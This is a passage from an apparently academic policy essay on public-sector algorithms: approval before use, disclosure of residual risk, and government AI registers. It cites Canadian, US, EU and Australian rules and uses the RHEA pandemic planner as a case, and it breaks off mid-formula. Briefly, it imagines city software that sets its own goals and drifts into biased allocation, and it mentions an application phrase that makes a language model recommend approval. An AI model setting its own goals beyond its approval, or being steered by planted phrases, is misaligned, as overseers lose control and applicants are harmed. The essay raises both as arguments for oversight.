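If no red line applies, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A decision needs discretion when officials have to balance conflicting goals in cases that are hard to classify in advance. An algorithm is trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests for the task and outsiders can inspect its code, training data and development. The higher the stakes, the stronger the evidence has to be. Staff trust in the algorithm is irrelevant to this assessment, because people often distrust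 accurate predictions and believe poor ones.

| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm makes all or most of the decision | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

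Real cases fall somewhere between these corners.

The agency also has to show that its staff make better decisions with the algorithm than without it. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are cheap and expose obvious problems, and then repeating them with the officials who would use the system. The agency would also plan how to monitor the system once it is in use, for instance by checking whether officials overrule it more often for one racial group. None of the policies Green surveyed in 2022 required such experiments before a system was used.

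For the second stage, Green offers two models. The first is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the elected council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The department publishes a report on the technology's uses and effects, and the council discusses the report at an open meeting before approving or rejecting the proposal. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests notice-and-comment, the American procedure in which an agency publishes a draft regulation, takes comments from anyone, and explains how the final version responds to them.

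These two models differ more than Green's proposal implies. In Cambridge, the council can reject a system before it is used. Under notice-and-comment, the public reviews the proposal, but the agency makes the final decision without needing another body's approval. A court may overturn that decision later if somebody sues.

### Trying the table on two tools

A health ministry might want to use RHEA to plan pandemic restrictions. This decision requires a great deal of discretion because the ministry must weigh infections against jobs, schooling and freedom of movement. The evidence for RHEA is weak because its designers evaluated its plans with the same predictor they had used to search for them. RHEA therefore belongs in the top right corner, where people decide without AI.

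But RHEA does two jobs, and the table is more useful if the ministry considers them separately. An outsider can test the infection forecasts on new data, whereas choosing a plan from the Pareto front is a value judgement. If the predictor passed an independent test, the ministry could ask for permission to use its forecasts and leave the choice of plan to ministers. Green's experiments would be hard to run for that choice, because there is no agreed right answer to compare a minister's decision with. A researcher could at least test whether officials understand the forecasts' uncertainty and notice an error planted in them.

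Smart Check is harder to place. Deciding whether a welfare application deserves investigation takes some judgement, though less than choosing a pandemic plan. Before the pilot, Amsterdam could have used its test results to argue for one of the two lower boxes, but after the pilot the model belonged in one of the upper ones. The approving body would have had only the evidence from before the pilot, so approving a limited trial would have been better than approving the full system.

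### What the rules in force require

Several governments have adopted something like Green's first stage. They differ much more on the second.

| Scheme | Who assesses the system | Who approves it | Does the public have a say? | Can anyone refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Directive | The department, with outside reviewers for all but the lowest-risk systems | In the 2023 text, the department's head at level III and ministers at level IV | Encouraged | Yes, at the two highest levels |
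| EU AI Act, Article 27 | The organisation that will use it | Nobody | Encouraged | Not at this stage |
| HUDERIA | Whoever adopts the method | Nobody | Yes, as one step of the method | No |
| US federal rules | The agency, including a reviewer who did not develop the system | An agency official who accepts the risk | Encouraged | Yes, inside the agency |

None of the four gives the final decision to a body outside the executive. The clearest precedent for doing so is still Cambridge's ordinance, which covers surveillance technology in one American city.

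#### Canada

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied to new federal systems since April 2020. A department fills in a questionnaire when it begins the design and again before launch, then publishes the final result. According to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about protective measures, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for protective measures deducts 15% from its risk score. The final risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system at level I (up to 25%), II (up to 50%), III (up to 75%) or IV (above 75%).

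The deduction can lower a system's level and remove some requirements. A system with 93 risk points scores 55%, which is level III. If the department also earns 62 points for protective measures, the system's risk score falls to about 79 points, or 47%, which is level II. Under the 2023 text of the Directive, the system would no longer need a person to make the final decision or the department's head to approve it.

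Only 10 of the 77 points for protective measures are for consultation, so a department that consulted nobody could still earn 87% of the points and claim the deduction. The instructions also have departments choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the correct one, which makes a system look safer when the question is about risk.

Outside reviewers are supposed to catch such problems. In Canada, at least one expert must review a system rated level II or III, and at least two must review a system rated level IV. The federal government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* has them check the questionnaire first, because its score determines which rules apply. The department allows perhaps one to three months for the review and publishes it, or a plain-language summary, before launch.

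But the department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, although the guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest. It can also reject their recommendations if it gives reasons, which it is encouraged but not required to publish. The review then goes to the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme that would use the system. The reviewers are in much the same position as West Midlands Police's ethics committee, whose advice the chief constable can ignore.

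An overseer whose approval is required can stop a system from being used. Under the 2023 text of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, level III systems need approval from the deputy head, who runs the department that will use the system. Only level IV systems need approval from outside the department, which comes from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments in June 2025 strengthened senior officials' accountability and the requirements for testing. The Treasury Board Secretariat oversees compliance, but its guidance contains no figures on how many departments comply.

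#### The United States

US federal agencies follow an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A system can qualify even if a person makes the final decision. The agency has to test the system, assess its impact, and have the assessment reviewed by someone who did not help develop the system. An official then signs to accept the risk. OMB wants agencies to give this responsibility to officials "at the lowest appropriate level", whereas Canada sends its riskiest systems to ministers for approval.

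Agencies had a year to comply, after which they had to stop using any high-impact system that didn't meet the requirements. This is a stronger sanction than a critical report, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer has to renew each waiver every year and report it to OMB, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

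The United States also exempts small, temporary pilots if the chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies should still follow the requirements where practicable. Canada's rules cover a pilot if its results affect real people. A trial like Amsterdam's would have needed a full assessment in Canada but might not have needed one in the United States.

*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the memorandum with the one it replaced. The 2024 version required public notice and let people opt out of some systems, while the new one only encourages agencies to consult the public. Langevin also looks at how four agencies handle waivers. Two expected to issue none, and two, including the Department of Homeland Security, had not disclosed whether they had any. The agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C. was still writing its procedure.

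Most of these agencies' plans date from autumn 2025, before the deadline to comply, so they don't show what happened afterwards. The earlier record is discouraging. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required by the main federal AI rules of the time, and found that nearly half of agencies had failed to publish lists of their AI systems.

#### Europe

Article 27 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires public bodies and some companies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most of the systems on the Act's high-risk list. They have to describe how and how often they will use the system, who could be affected, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They then send the results to the market surveillance authority.

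Article 27 does not require the organisation to wait for the authority's reply or approval before launch, though the authority can investigate later and order changes. The Act's preamble suggests, but does not require, involving affected groups and independent experts where appropriate. Nobody can yet say how well public bodies comply, because the Digital Omnibus also postponed the Article 27 duty to December 2027.

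The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method, which its AI committee adopted in November 2024, is more demanding. Its users first study the context, including whether AI suits the problem at all. They consult the people the system might affect, judge how serious, widespread, reversible and likely each harm is, and write a plan to reduce it. This comes closer than Article 27 to Green's first stage. But HUDERIA is guidance that states and organisations may adopt, adapt or ignore, and it does not require anyone to approve a system before it is used.

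#### Australia

Australia is still designing its rules. In 2023 the royal commission on Robodebt, the unlawful debt-recovery scheme, recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on one (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). *Robodebt ruins*, by Brookes, reports that the government has set aside more than A$10 million for the framework and for restoring an abolished watchdog on administrative decisions. Brookes expects the framework to include a right to seek review, better disclosure and independent scrutiny. None of these would by itself require anyone to approve a system before it is used.

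Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill for a mandatory framework on 7 September 2026 (Chaney, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review, and criticises the government for still not committing to safeguards. That criticism is hard to reconcile with the July announcement, although a promise to develop a framework is much weaker than a promise of particular protections. Meanwhile, agencies have kept introducing systems. The aged-care algorithm is already in use, so any new rule will apply to it only after staff, budgets and families have come to depend on it.

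### Tools that advise on general policy

Most of these rules would not apply to a system like RHEA. Canada's Directive applies to administrative decisions, which affect the rights, privileges or interests of particular clients. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says that systems supporting policy decisions, for example, are out of scope, and suggests that departments consider following the Directive voluntarily. The Directive therefore covers software that summarises one person's file for an official, but not software that recommends closing every school in a province.

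Article 27 has the same gap, because it follows the AI Act's high-risk list. HUDERIA could cover such a system, since it deals with democracy as well as individual rights, but only if a government chose to use it.

The American test is the most promising binding test, because a pandemic plan can significantly affect safety whether or not it names anyone. If a federal agency adopted a plan mainly because a model had recommended it, the model's output would arguably be a principal basis for the decision. But an agency shown a Pareto front could reply that officials had weighed many factors and that the model had only supplied options. The agency itself would be the first to judge that argument. The memorandum also applies only to federal agencies, and American states impose many pandemic restrictions.

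A respectable reason for the gap is that people subject to individual state decisions need procedural protection because they can't easily defend themselves through politics, whereas a general policy affects many voters, who can. This argument applies better to the policy than to the model behind it, because voters can see that the schools are closed but not that the model overestimated how much closing them would help.

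Administrative law can also cover measures that apply beyond individual cases. *The Use of Algorithmic Systems by Public Administrations* notes that the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers counts legal acts of general application as administrative acts. A government could extend its approval rule to any system that is a main basis for a measure affecting a large population. To keep the rule manageable, it could exempt ordinary spreadsheets and research that never reaches a decision-maker. An independent statistical body could test the predictor, and a parliamentary committee could approve the goals and how to measure cost.

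### Delay and the organised few

Requiring approval delays good systems as well as bad ones, and the existing process may harm people in the meantime. Amsterdam's caseworkers, for example, had biases of their own. An approving body should therefore compare a system with what the agency does now rather than with a perfect system. Green adds that an agency that rejects an algorithm could improve the existing process in some other way.

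The amount of review work looks manageable if governments limit it to serious cases. Caputo counted 445 high-impact uses in American federal agencies. If one expert took two months to review each, the total would be about 74 years of work, or 74 people for a year. Reviewing all 3,611 reported uses would take about 600 years of work. Agencies can reduce the work further by reviewing closely related uses together, which OMB recommends, and by preparing the evidence during development. If a system has to wait a year because nobody started the review until launch day, the delay is mostly due to bad planning.

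The objection that consultations attract an unrepresentative group is harder to answer. When Australia's government asked the public about its planned framework, it received 20 short survey responses and just over 40 submissions, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. Software companies and professional associations usually have the time and training to answer a consultation paper, but few of the welfare recipients whom Robodebt wronged are likely to.

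A government can still learn from a few dozen submissions if it treats them as arguments instead of votes, since one good objection may reveal a fault that officials had missed. To claim that the public agrees, it needs elected representatives, as in Cambridge, or a panel chosen to resemble the population. It can also pay benefit recipients to take part and go to the places where they already meet. Green admits that robust public participation remains an open challenge, and he offers no figures on how often Cambridge's council has refused a proposal. These matter because a council that approves everything after a short discussion would add delay without much protection.

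Approval can also make a bad system harder to criticise, as Green says of human review. An agency can answer complaints by pointing out that the system was approved. Deloitte and Amsterdam's Personal Data Commission both approved Smart Check, but their approval would have done little to help an applicant whom the model wrongly flagged. The approving body should publish which evidence persuaded it and what result would change its mind.

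### When approval should lapse

An approval covers a particular system doing a particular job, and both can change.

A system most clearly needs new approval when its purpose changes. Under Canada's rules, a department needs a new assessment if it uses a system for another service or a different group of clients. Suppose a labour ministry has approval to forecast which regions will need more job training. If a job centre later uses the same model to rank individual jobseekers, nobody has examined whether it is fair to them. In Canada, the new use would also bring the model under the Directive, which did not cover it as a policy tool.

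It is harder to decide when a new version of a system needs another assessment. The Government of Canada requires one when a department upgrades what a system can do, but not for security patches or for retraining that doesn't significantly affect how it functions. But retraining can change how a system treats different groups. When Amsterdam's team retrained Smart Check with different weights on past cases, one gap between groups nearly closed and others grew.

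An approval could set limits in advance, such as the highest acceptable rate of wrongful flags for each group, to avoid arguments about what counts as a significant change. The agency would repeat the same tests after every retraining and lose its approval if the new version exceeded a limit. If a supplier can replace the model behind an online service, the contract also has to require the supplier to notify the agency, which may otherwise not know that it is using a new version.

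A system can become outdated without being changed. For example, a model trained on earlier infections may badly misjudge the effect of a restriction once most people are vaccinated. A system should therefore need new approval when new data show that its forecasts have become too inaccurate, even if its code is the same.

More autonomy should also require fresh approval. Santoro describes an imaginary city whose management software saves money, so officials authorise an update that lets it set intermediate goals for itself. Investment gradually moves to neighbourhoods that already perform well, and more police go to areas with more recorded crime, where they record still more. The software is working as designed, and no single decision looks wrong. The earlier approval to coordinate services would not have settled whether the software should also set its own goals.

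The organisation using a system usually decides when to review it. Under Article 27, the organisation updates its assessment if it considers the information out of date. Canadian departments set their own review schedules, and American agencies have similar freedom, although they must renew waivers annually. With a fixed expiry date, the agency would have to justify continuing to use the system, instead of its critics having to justify stopping. If the approval expired a few months before the supplier's contract, the review would happen while the agency could still choose another supplier, or none.

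## What would disclosing the remaining risks involve?

Whoever approves a system decides that its remaining risks are worth taking. Other people can question that decision only if they know the risks. RHEA's designers wanted deployers to disclose these risks but did not specify what the disclosure should contain. Safety engineers have long faced the same problem with machines and medical devices, and AI law has borrowed their terms.

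### What the standards and the law ask for

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises writers of international standards on safety, defines residual risk as the "risk remaining after risk reduction measures have been implemented". For example, a driver can still die in a car with good brakes, seat belts and airbags. A legal commentary, *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), also quotes the standard definition of an acceptable or tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context because of "the current values of society". Engineers can estimate how much risk remains, but they have no special authority to decide whether society accepts it.

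The AI Act uses both ideas. Article 9(5) (European Commission, *Article 9*, consolidated version of July 2026) requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control those it can't eliminate, and supply information about the system. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be "judged to be acceptable".

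The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the provider to write instructions for the organisation that will use the system. The instructions must state how accurate the system was in tests, what could make it less accurate, and which foreseeable uses or misuses could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider has to report how well the system works for particular groups only "when appropriate".

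The Commission's 2021 draft required residual risks to be acceptable and added, "Those residual risks shall be communicated to the user." The final Article 9 omits that sentence. A welfare office will still learn which circumstances create a risk, but neither article expressly entitles it to the provider's list of accepted risks or the reasons for accepting them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Under item MANAGE 1.4, organisations should document the negative residual risks ("the sum of all unmitigated risks") to those who acquire a system and to its end users.

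| Rule | The organisation using the system | The regulator | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9(5) | Receives the information listed in Article 13 | Can demand the provider's risk documentation | Nobody has to tell them |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Must receive the instructions | Can demand them | Should find them in an EU database for most listed systems, but not those for policing or migration |
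| NIST, MANAGE 1.4 | The documentation should cover risks to it | Nobody has to tell it | Nobody has to tell them |

These columns cover benefit applicants only as members of the public. The AI Act separately requires organisations to tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, but not how often the system is wrong.

Article 9 covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. This matters for disclosure because, read literally, the article lets a provider leave out the risks that are most certain to remain.

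### Who decides that a risk is acceptable?

Article 9(5) does not specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable. Since the duty falls on the provider, the provider will normally judge first, and a regulator may disagree later. NIST's framework also leaves each organisation to set its own tolerance for risk.

Legal scholars were arguing about the word "acceptable" before the AI Act was final. The Commission's draft would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable because a provider can always add another precaution. A speed limit of 5 km/h, for instance, would make roads safer but cars nearly useless.

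In 2010 the European Commission objected to a medical device standard that let manufacturers weigh the cost of a precaution against its benefit. The revised standard required them to reduce risks "without there being room for economic considerations". The organisations that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer had done enough. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep weighing costs, but in a separate document. The strict rule had encouraged companies to hide the reasoning that regulators most needed to see.

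Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a reasonableness test from negligence law. It compares the likelihood and severity of harm with what a precaution would cost and how much it would reduce the system's usefulness. The comparison should be weighted in favour of taking the precaution. Under the British test of "as low as reasonably practicable", a company can skip a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A precaution that costs €50,000 and prevents €40,000 of harm would fail a simple comparison, but the British test would probably require it.

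They take seriously the objection that companies will choose the cheaper option when in doubt. They also doubt that standards bodies, whose members come mostly from the technology industry, have the legitimacy to decide about fundamental rights. They therefore wanted regulators to guide the judgement and affected people to contribute to it. The European Parliament had proposed involving "experts and external stakeholders" where relevant. The final Article 9(5) adopted Parliament's standard of technical feasibility but omitted this proposal.

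Three years later, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, reported that the Commission had still not presented a method for calculating risk. They read the Act as weighing harms against a system's purpose and the burden of regulation, but giving priority to severity, so that harm to the core of a fundamental right is unacceptable however useful the system is. Some scholars object to measuring rights at all, but Gasiola and colleagues argue that courts already rank one right above another and sometimes award money for a violation. For example, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay one person €400 for unlawfully transferring their personal data.

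Reasonableness is the more workable test, but a provider should not be the only one applying it. The provider pays for precautions, while benefit applicants suffer most of the errors. A body that approves a system before use could make the judgement instead and publish the risks it accepted and its reasons.

### From 400 errors to 238

Suppose, to invent an example, that a welfare office makes 10,000 decisions a year with the help of software, and that 4% of them wrongly refuse someone a benefit. That is 400 errors. Human reviewers catch 30% of these, which leaves 280. A quarter of those 280 people appeal, and 60% of the 70 appeals succeed, so another 42 people get their benefit. The other 238 do not:

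$$10{,}000 \times 0.04 \times (1-0.30) \times (1-0.25 \times 0.60) = 238$$

The office could truthfully advertise 96% accuracy, human review of every case and a 60% success rate on appeal without the public learning about the 238 people. The calculation leaves out any correct decisions that reviewers change to wrong ones, which would add to the total.

A single total can hide which people the errors affect. Suppose 8,000 of the decisions concern people fluent in the official language and 2,000 concern people who aren't.

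| | Everyone | Fluent | Not fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong at first | 400 | 240 | 160 |
| Still wrong after review | 280 | 168 | 112 |
| Appeals | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Successful appeals | 42 | 36 | 6 |
| Still wrong at the end | 238 | 132 | 106 |
| Share of decisions still wrong | 2.4% | 1.7% | 5.3% |

Before appeals, people who aren't fluent are 2.7 times as likely as the others to receive a wrong decision. After appeals, they are 3.2 times as likely to be left with one, because fewer of them appeal. In this example, appeals reduce the total number of errors but make the inequality worse, which nobody could tell from the total alone.

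The total also treats all harms as equal. Suppose 228 of the 238 people lose €40 each and the other ten lose €9,000 each. The average loss of about €416 doesn't show that ten people lost so much that they may have been unable to pay their rent. The usual formula for expected risk, which multiplies each harm's probability by its severity and adds up the results, has the same weakness. Gasiola and colleagues point out that it can make an extremely severe but unlikely harm look minor. A disclosure should therefore list the most serious harms separately.

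Each rate in the calculation is uncertain too. If the office got the 4% error rate by rechecking 500 randomly chosen decisions and finding 20 errors, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 2.6% to 6.1%. With the other rates unchanged, between about 155 and 363 people would be left with a wrong decision. The 30% catch rate may be even less certain, because the office can calculate it only after finding errors that its reviewers missed.

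An office can also make the same risk look small or large by choosing what to count. The chance that any one decision ends in an uncorrected error is 2.4%. For someone whom the office reassesses every month, the chance of at least one such error in a year is about 25%, if the errors are independent. Gasiola and colleagues worry about "risk hacking", in which providers and users of a system pick whichever interpretation makes it look safest. Some could avoid collecting data, then report that they had observed no harm. Gasiola and colleagues would require estimates under several interpretations, so the welfare office would have to publish both the 2.4% and the 25%.

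Figures on remaining risks go out of date, so a disclosure should give its date and the version of the system it describes. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a paper on large technology companies and human rights in the EU, recommends tracking errors, discriminatory outcomes and complaints while a system is in use.

### Risks that can only be described

Some risks have no meaningful rate. Suppose a minister has already promised to reopen workplaces. Officials run a system like RHEA with different cost settings until a plan with open workplaces appears on the Pareto front, then publish that run as the scientific basis for the decision. Every forecast in that run may be accurate. Nobody knows how many ministers would do this, and those who did it well would leave little evidence. An estimate of, say, 2% would be worse than no estimate, because somebody might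 add it to measured risks as if it had also been measured.

A disclosure can still explain how the misuse would work, who could carry it out and what would make it harder. A rule could require the officials to keep a dated record of every run and its settings. An auditor could then check whether they tried 30 settings and published the result from only one, and whether they made the promise before the analysis.

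Harms to privacy are also often hard to count. If someone doesn't claim a benefit because they fear surveillance, nobody will record an error. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking the severity of these harms, for example from low to very high, instead of pricing them. That is sensible if the disclosure also identifies who did the ranking, since a welfare office and a claimant may rank the same intrusion differently.

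General policy advice involves more of these risks than decisions about individuals do, because there is no set of 10,000 similar decisions from which to calculate an error rate.

### What RHEA's disclosure could contain

A health ministry that wanted to use RHEA could already publish a useful disclosure. The table below lists each benefit alongside the relevant risks. Nearly everything in it comes from what Meyerson and colleagues report about their own system.

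| Stated benefit | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| RHEA improved on about 75% of the best plans copied from experts. | The same predictor shaped the plans and scored them. The copies' rankings matched the originals' with a correlation of only about 0.7. |
| It offers a range of plans, from light to strict. | The model costs all interventions alike, so a plan that looks cheap could do great harm to schools or jobs. |
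| It can plan restrictions 90 days ahead. | Prediction errors can compound over time. The designers evolved the plans for 20 regions over one 90-day period in early 2021. |
| Decision-makers would be likely to choose its plans. | The designers inferred this from how strict governments had been. They did no user studies. |
| People can trace a plan's origins and audit the networks. | The software that ran the evolution is partly proprietary, though the designers have published the algorithms and the predictor. |
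| One run takes about nine hours on an ordinary server and uses about 1 kWh of electricity. | Cheap runs also make it easy to repeat the analysis until it supports a decision already made. |

The last risk combines the designers' warning about bad actors with their energy figures, and they do not draw that connection themselves.

A ministry would need to explain what some of these risks mean in practice. Suppose real cases grow 1% faster each day than the predictor expects. After 30 days there would be about 35% more cases than forecast, and after 90 days nearly two and a half times as many. The error would also affect the advice, because each network uses the previous 21 days of cases as input. From day 22 of a plan, all of these inputs are forecasts unless somebody enters the real counts. The designers suggest adding measures of uncertainty and having people watch for "glaring errors".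 An error of 1% a day is not glaring at first, so the ministry should also set a date for comparing the forecasts with real cases.

The cost measure leaves out the effort of changing interventions, as well as the differences between them. Some of RHEA's plans use fewer interventions than the experts' plans, which could make them easier to explain to the public, but change them more often. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that frequent changes take effort to implement, but their cost measure only adds up strictness. It also counts future costs as much as present ones, though some governments might want to give future costs less weight.

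The ministry would have to supply some information itself, including a range of likely cases for its own region and the effects on different groups. On the existing evidence, the benefits justify trying RHEA alongside the ministry's usual advisers to see whether it suggests options they missed, but not adopting one of its plans just because it scored well.

### Objections and tiered access

Agencies and suppliers have reasons to withhold some of this information, and the usual remedy is tiered access. The public could see error rates, differences between groups, the most serious harms and the uncertainty. Someone who received a decision could also see which facts counted in their case. An external overseer would see everything, including code, data and logs, under a duty of confidentiality.

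It is reasonable to worry that disclosing some details would help people game the system. If a welfare office announces that cash deposits above €5,000 trigger an investigation, dishonest applicants will deposit €4,900. But nobody can evade an investigation by learning that the software wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants. In the SyRI case, tiered access would have let the judges or an expert they appointed examine the secret risk model privately, while the public saw how often it was wrong.

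Trade secrets need similar treatment. The company behind COMPAS, the American reoffending score, refused to reveal how it weighed different facts because its method was proprietary. A supplier may have a legitimate interest in protecting its method from competitors, but that interest does not extend to the product's error rate, which can be disclosed separately. Outsiders can test RHEA's published predictor, for example, without the proprietary software that ran the evolution. An overseer with a contractual right of access could examine what remains secret.

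For security flaws, timing matters as much as who has access. If researchers discover that a certain phrase in an application makes a language model recommend approval, publishing the phrase immediately would invite fraud. Software security researchers commonly tell the supplier first and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. Without a deadline, the supplier could keep an embarrassing flaw secret for years. The same practice could work here, as long as the overseer is also told at the start and can suspend the affected function.

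Officials may also fear that disclosure will alarm the public. A headline about 238 people wrongly refused benefits could end a system that makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers it replaced. The best remedy is to measure the caseworkers' error rate before the change and publish it beside the software's. If the software is better, the comparison will help defend it. If people still object because the errors fall on one group, or because they don't want software judging claimants at all, they have understood the disclosure and disagree with the policy.

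A drawback of tiered access is that the public has to trust an overseer's account of material it can't see. The overseer can reduce this problem by publishing its conclusions, a list of what it withheld and the reason for each omission. Some information can also be disclosed once it no longer needs protection. For example, an agency has little reason to hide the exact threshold of a fraud model it stopped using five years ago.

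Tiered access does little to stop suppliers and agencies from using disclosure to shift blame. A supplier can warn that its software makes mistakes, leave the agency to check every result, and blame the agency for any mistake it misses. The agency can pass the same warning to its caseworkers. Gaube and colleagues describe the danger of making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it. Applicants are in an even weaker position because they can't take their claim to another welfare office.

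Article 9(5) requires design changes and other controls as well as information, so a warning can't replace those controls. A disclosure should also name who has to reduce each remaining risk and confirm that they have the time, money and authority to do it. For example, if reviewers are supposed to catch the software's errors, the welfare office should publish how many minutes they get for each case.

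## Do public registers let outsiders hold governments to account?

Disclosing a system's risks does little good if nobody can find the disclosure. A freedom of information request can uncover details only if somebody already suspects that the system exists. Governments have set up algorithm registers partly to remove that obstacle. A register is a public list of the algorithms or AI systems that public bodies use, with a standard set of facts about each.

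Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020. The Netherlands opened a national one in December 2022, and Canada's federal government followed in November 2025. Such lists are still unusual. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government. Only three of them reported a list that agencies had to fill in, and ten more had voluntary ones.

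### How a system gets onto a register

The agency that uses a system normally writes the register entry. According to slides by Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet (2023) on how organisations do this, the last steps are review, publication and maintenance. Staff translate the material for its intended readers and should keep it up to date until the algorithm is retired. Organisations varied in how much attention they gave to keeping it up to date.

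*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) describes the Dutch national standard, which groups its fields under general information, responsible use, functioning and metadata. One of the more useful entries in the Dutch Algorithm Register is for Polis, an open-source program for analysing what large groups of people think. The entry names the developers, mentions a research institute that is studying the algorithm and links to the code, so a programmer who doubts the official description can check it.

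The rules on who must report vary, as the table shows. Germany has no national register, and the closest thing to one is MaKI, a platform whose full name means "marketplace of AI opportunities". The Chinese register covers companies rather than government, but it is a useful contrast because it has real sanctions.

| Register | Who reports | Who checks the entry | What happens if nobody reports |
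|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Central government and some other public bodies must | Nobody outside the organisation | No penalty, and the tool can still go into use |
| Netherlands | Public bodies may | Nobody outside the organisation has to | Nothing |
| Germany (MaKI) | Public bodies may | Outsiders can't tell | Nothing |
| China | Companies that offer AI services to the public must | The internet regulator | The company may not launch the service |

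In *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, Pi, Li and Singh (2026) compared the British and Chinese registers. A Chinese company must give the regulator a detailed security assessment of its algorithm and report any change within ten working days. The public sees only basic facts, such as the algorithm's name, owner and purpose, in Word documents that cannot be searched together. Pi and colleagues could not observe how thoroughly the regulator checks what it receives.

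Britain's register is a searchable website with much fuller records, but no outside body verifies them. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2022 that a reliable register would need regular review of its entries and some penalty for missing or incomplete ones.

A register also needs a rule about which systems belong on it. Peljto and colleagues point out that the European Commission's guidance on the AI Act does not count logistic regression as AI. Logistic regression is a standard formula for turning facts about a person into a probability. If a register adopted the Act's definition, a city could use such a formula to score benefit applicants without having to report it, although a wrong score would harm an applicant as much as one from a system that counts as AI.

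The British register can also omit tools for general policy advice, because its rules usually exclude tools for internal analysis or policy-making that do not materially affect citizens. A department could leave out a pandemic model like RHEA by arguing, as an American agency might, that the model only informed the ministers' decision.

### Missing fields and empty fields

Das and Guha collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries from 17 registers and similar lists. They checked which of 23 kinds of information each list had a field for, and measured missing fields separately from empty ones because different people are responsible for them. If a form has no field for appeals, for example, even a willing agency has no regular place to describe them, and only the people who run the register can add the field. An agency that leaves an existing field empty is responsible for the gap, which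 readers can at least see.

They treated two of the lists as one, which leaves 16 sets of fields to compare.

| Information | Lists with a field for it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| System's name and responsible organisation | 16 |
| Type of technology | 15 |
| Description, and stage of development or use | 14 |
| Risks | 2 (Netherlands, United States) |
| Legal basis | 2 (France, Netherlands) |
| External evaluation | 2 (France, United States) |
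| Appeals | 1 (United States) |

The low counts depend partly on how the researchers matched differently worded fields. For example, Pi and colleagues found that British records include impact assessments and measures to reduce risks, but Britain is not one of the two countries counted as having a field for risks. Even if the true counts were two or three higher, most registers would still lack fields for the facts that someone needs to challenge a system.

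The American list has 21 of the 23 fields, more than any other, but agencies fill in only 54.9% of them on average. Singapore's list has eight fields and Argentina's has five, and agencies fill in all of them. An average American record still has about 11.5 fields filled in, more than a complete Singaporean one, even though the United States would rank last by completeness. The more serious problem is that American agencies often leave out the appeals process, and the United States was the only country whose form had a field for it.

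British records are almost 100% complete by this measure, which counts any field that isn't empty as complete. In 2022 two police forces, Hampshire and Thames Valley, registered DARAT, a tool to help officers grade the risk of further domestic abuse. In the record, they listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before the tool went into use. Pi and colleagues found that nobody had added the assessment by 2025. The forces had also put the tool on hold, but readers could learn this only from other sources. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check is also out of date and still includes praise for the abandoned model.

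In Germany, Peljto and colleagues turned a proposal for a national register into checklists. They applied these to MaKI and to a second platform, which mainly presents research and industry projects. MaKI has fields for data protection impact assessments, but they were empty for every system the researchers examined, with no explanation. MaKI also lists a system's risk class without the reasoning behind it. The audit's overall scores are less informative, because a missing logo counts as much as a missing assessment of fundamental rights. The researchers also could not check many of the checklist items from outside.

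### Systems that never reach the list

A register doesn't show what is missing from it, but comparing it with a second list can reveal some omissions. Das and Guha compared several national registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, a collection of European cases. The national registers included 48 of the collection's 65 Norwegian cases, but only 6 of its 135 British cases and 9 of its 168 Dutch cases.

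Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If a register has $r$ systems, a second list has $s$, and $m$ are on both, then the total number of systems is roughly

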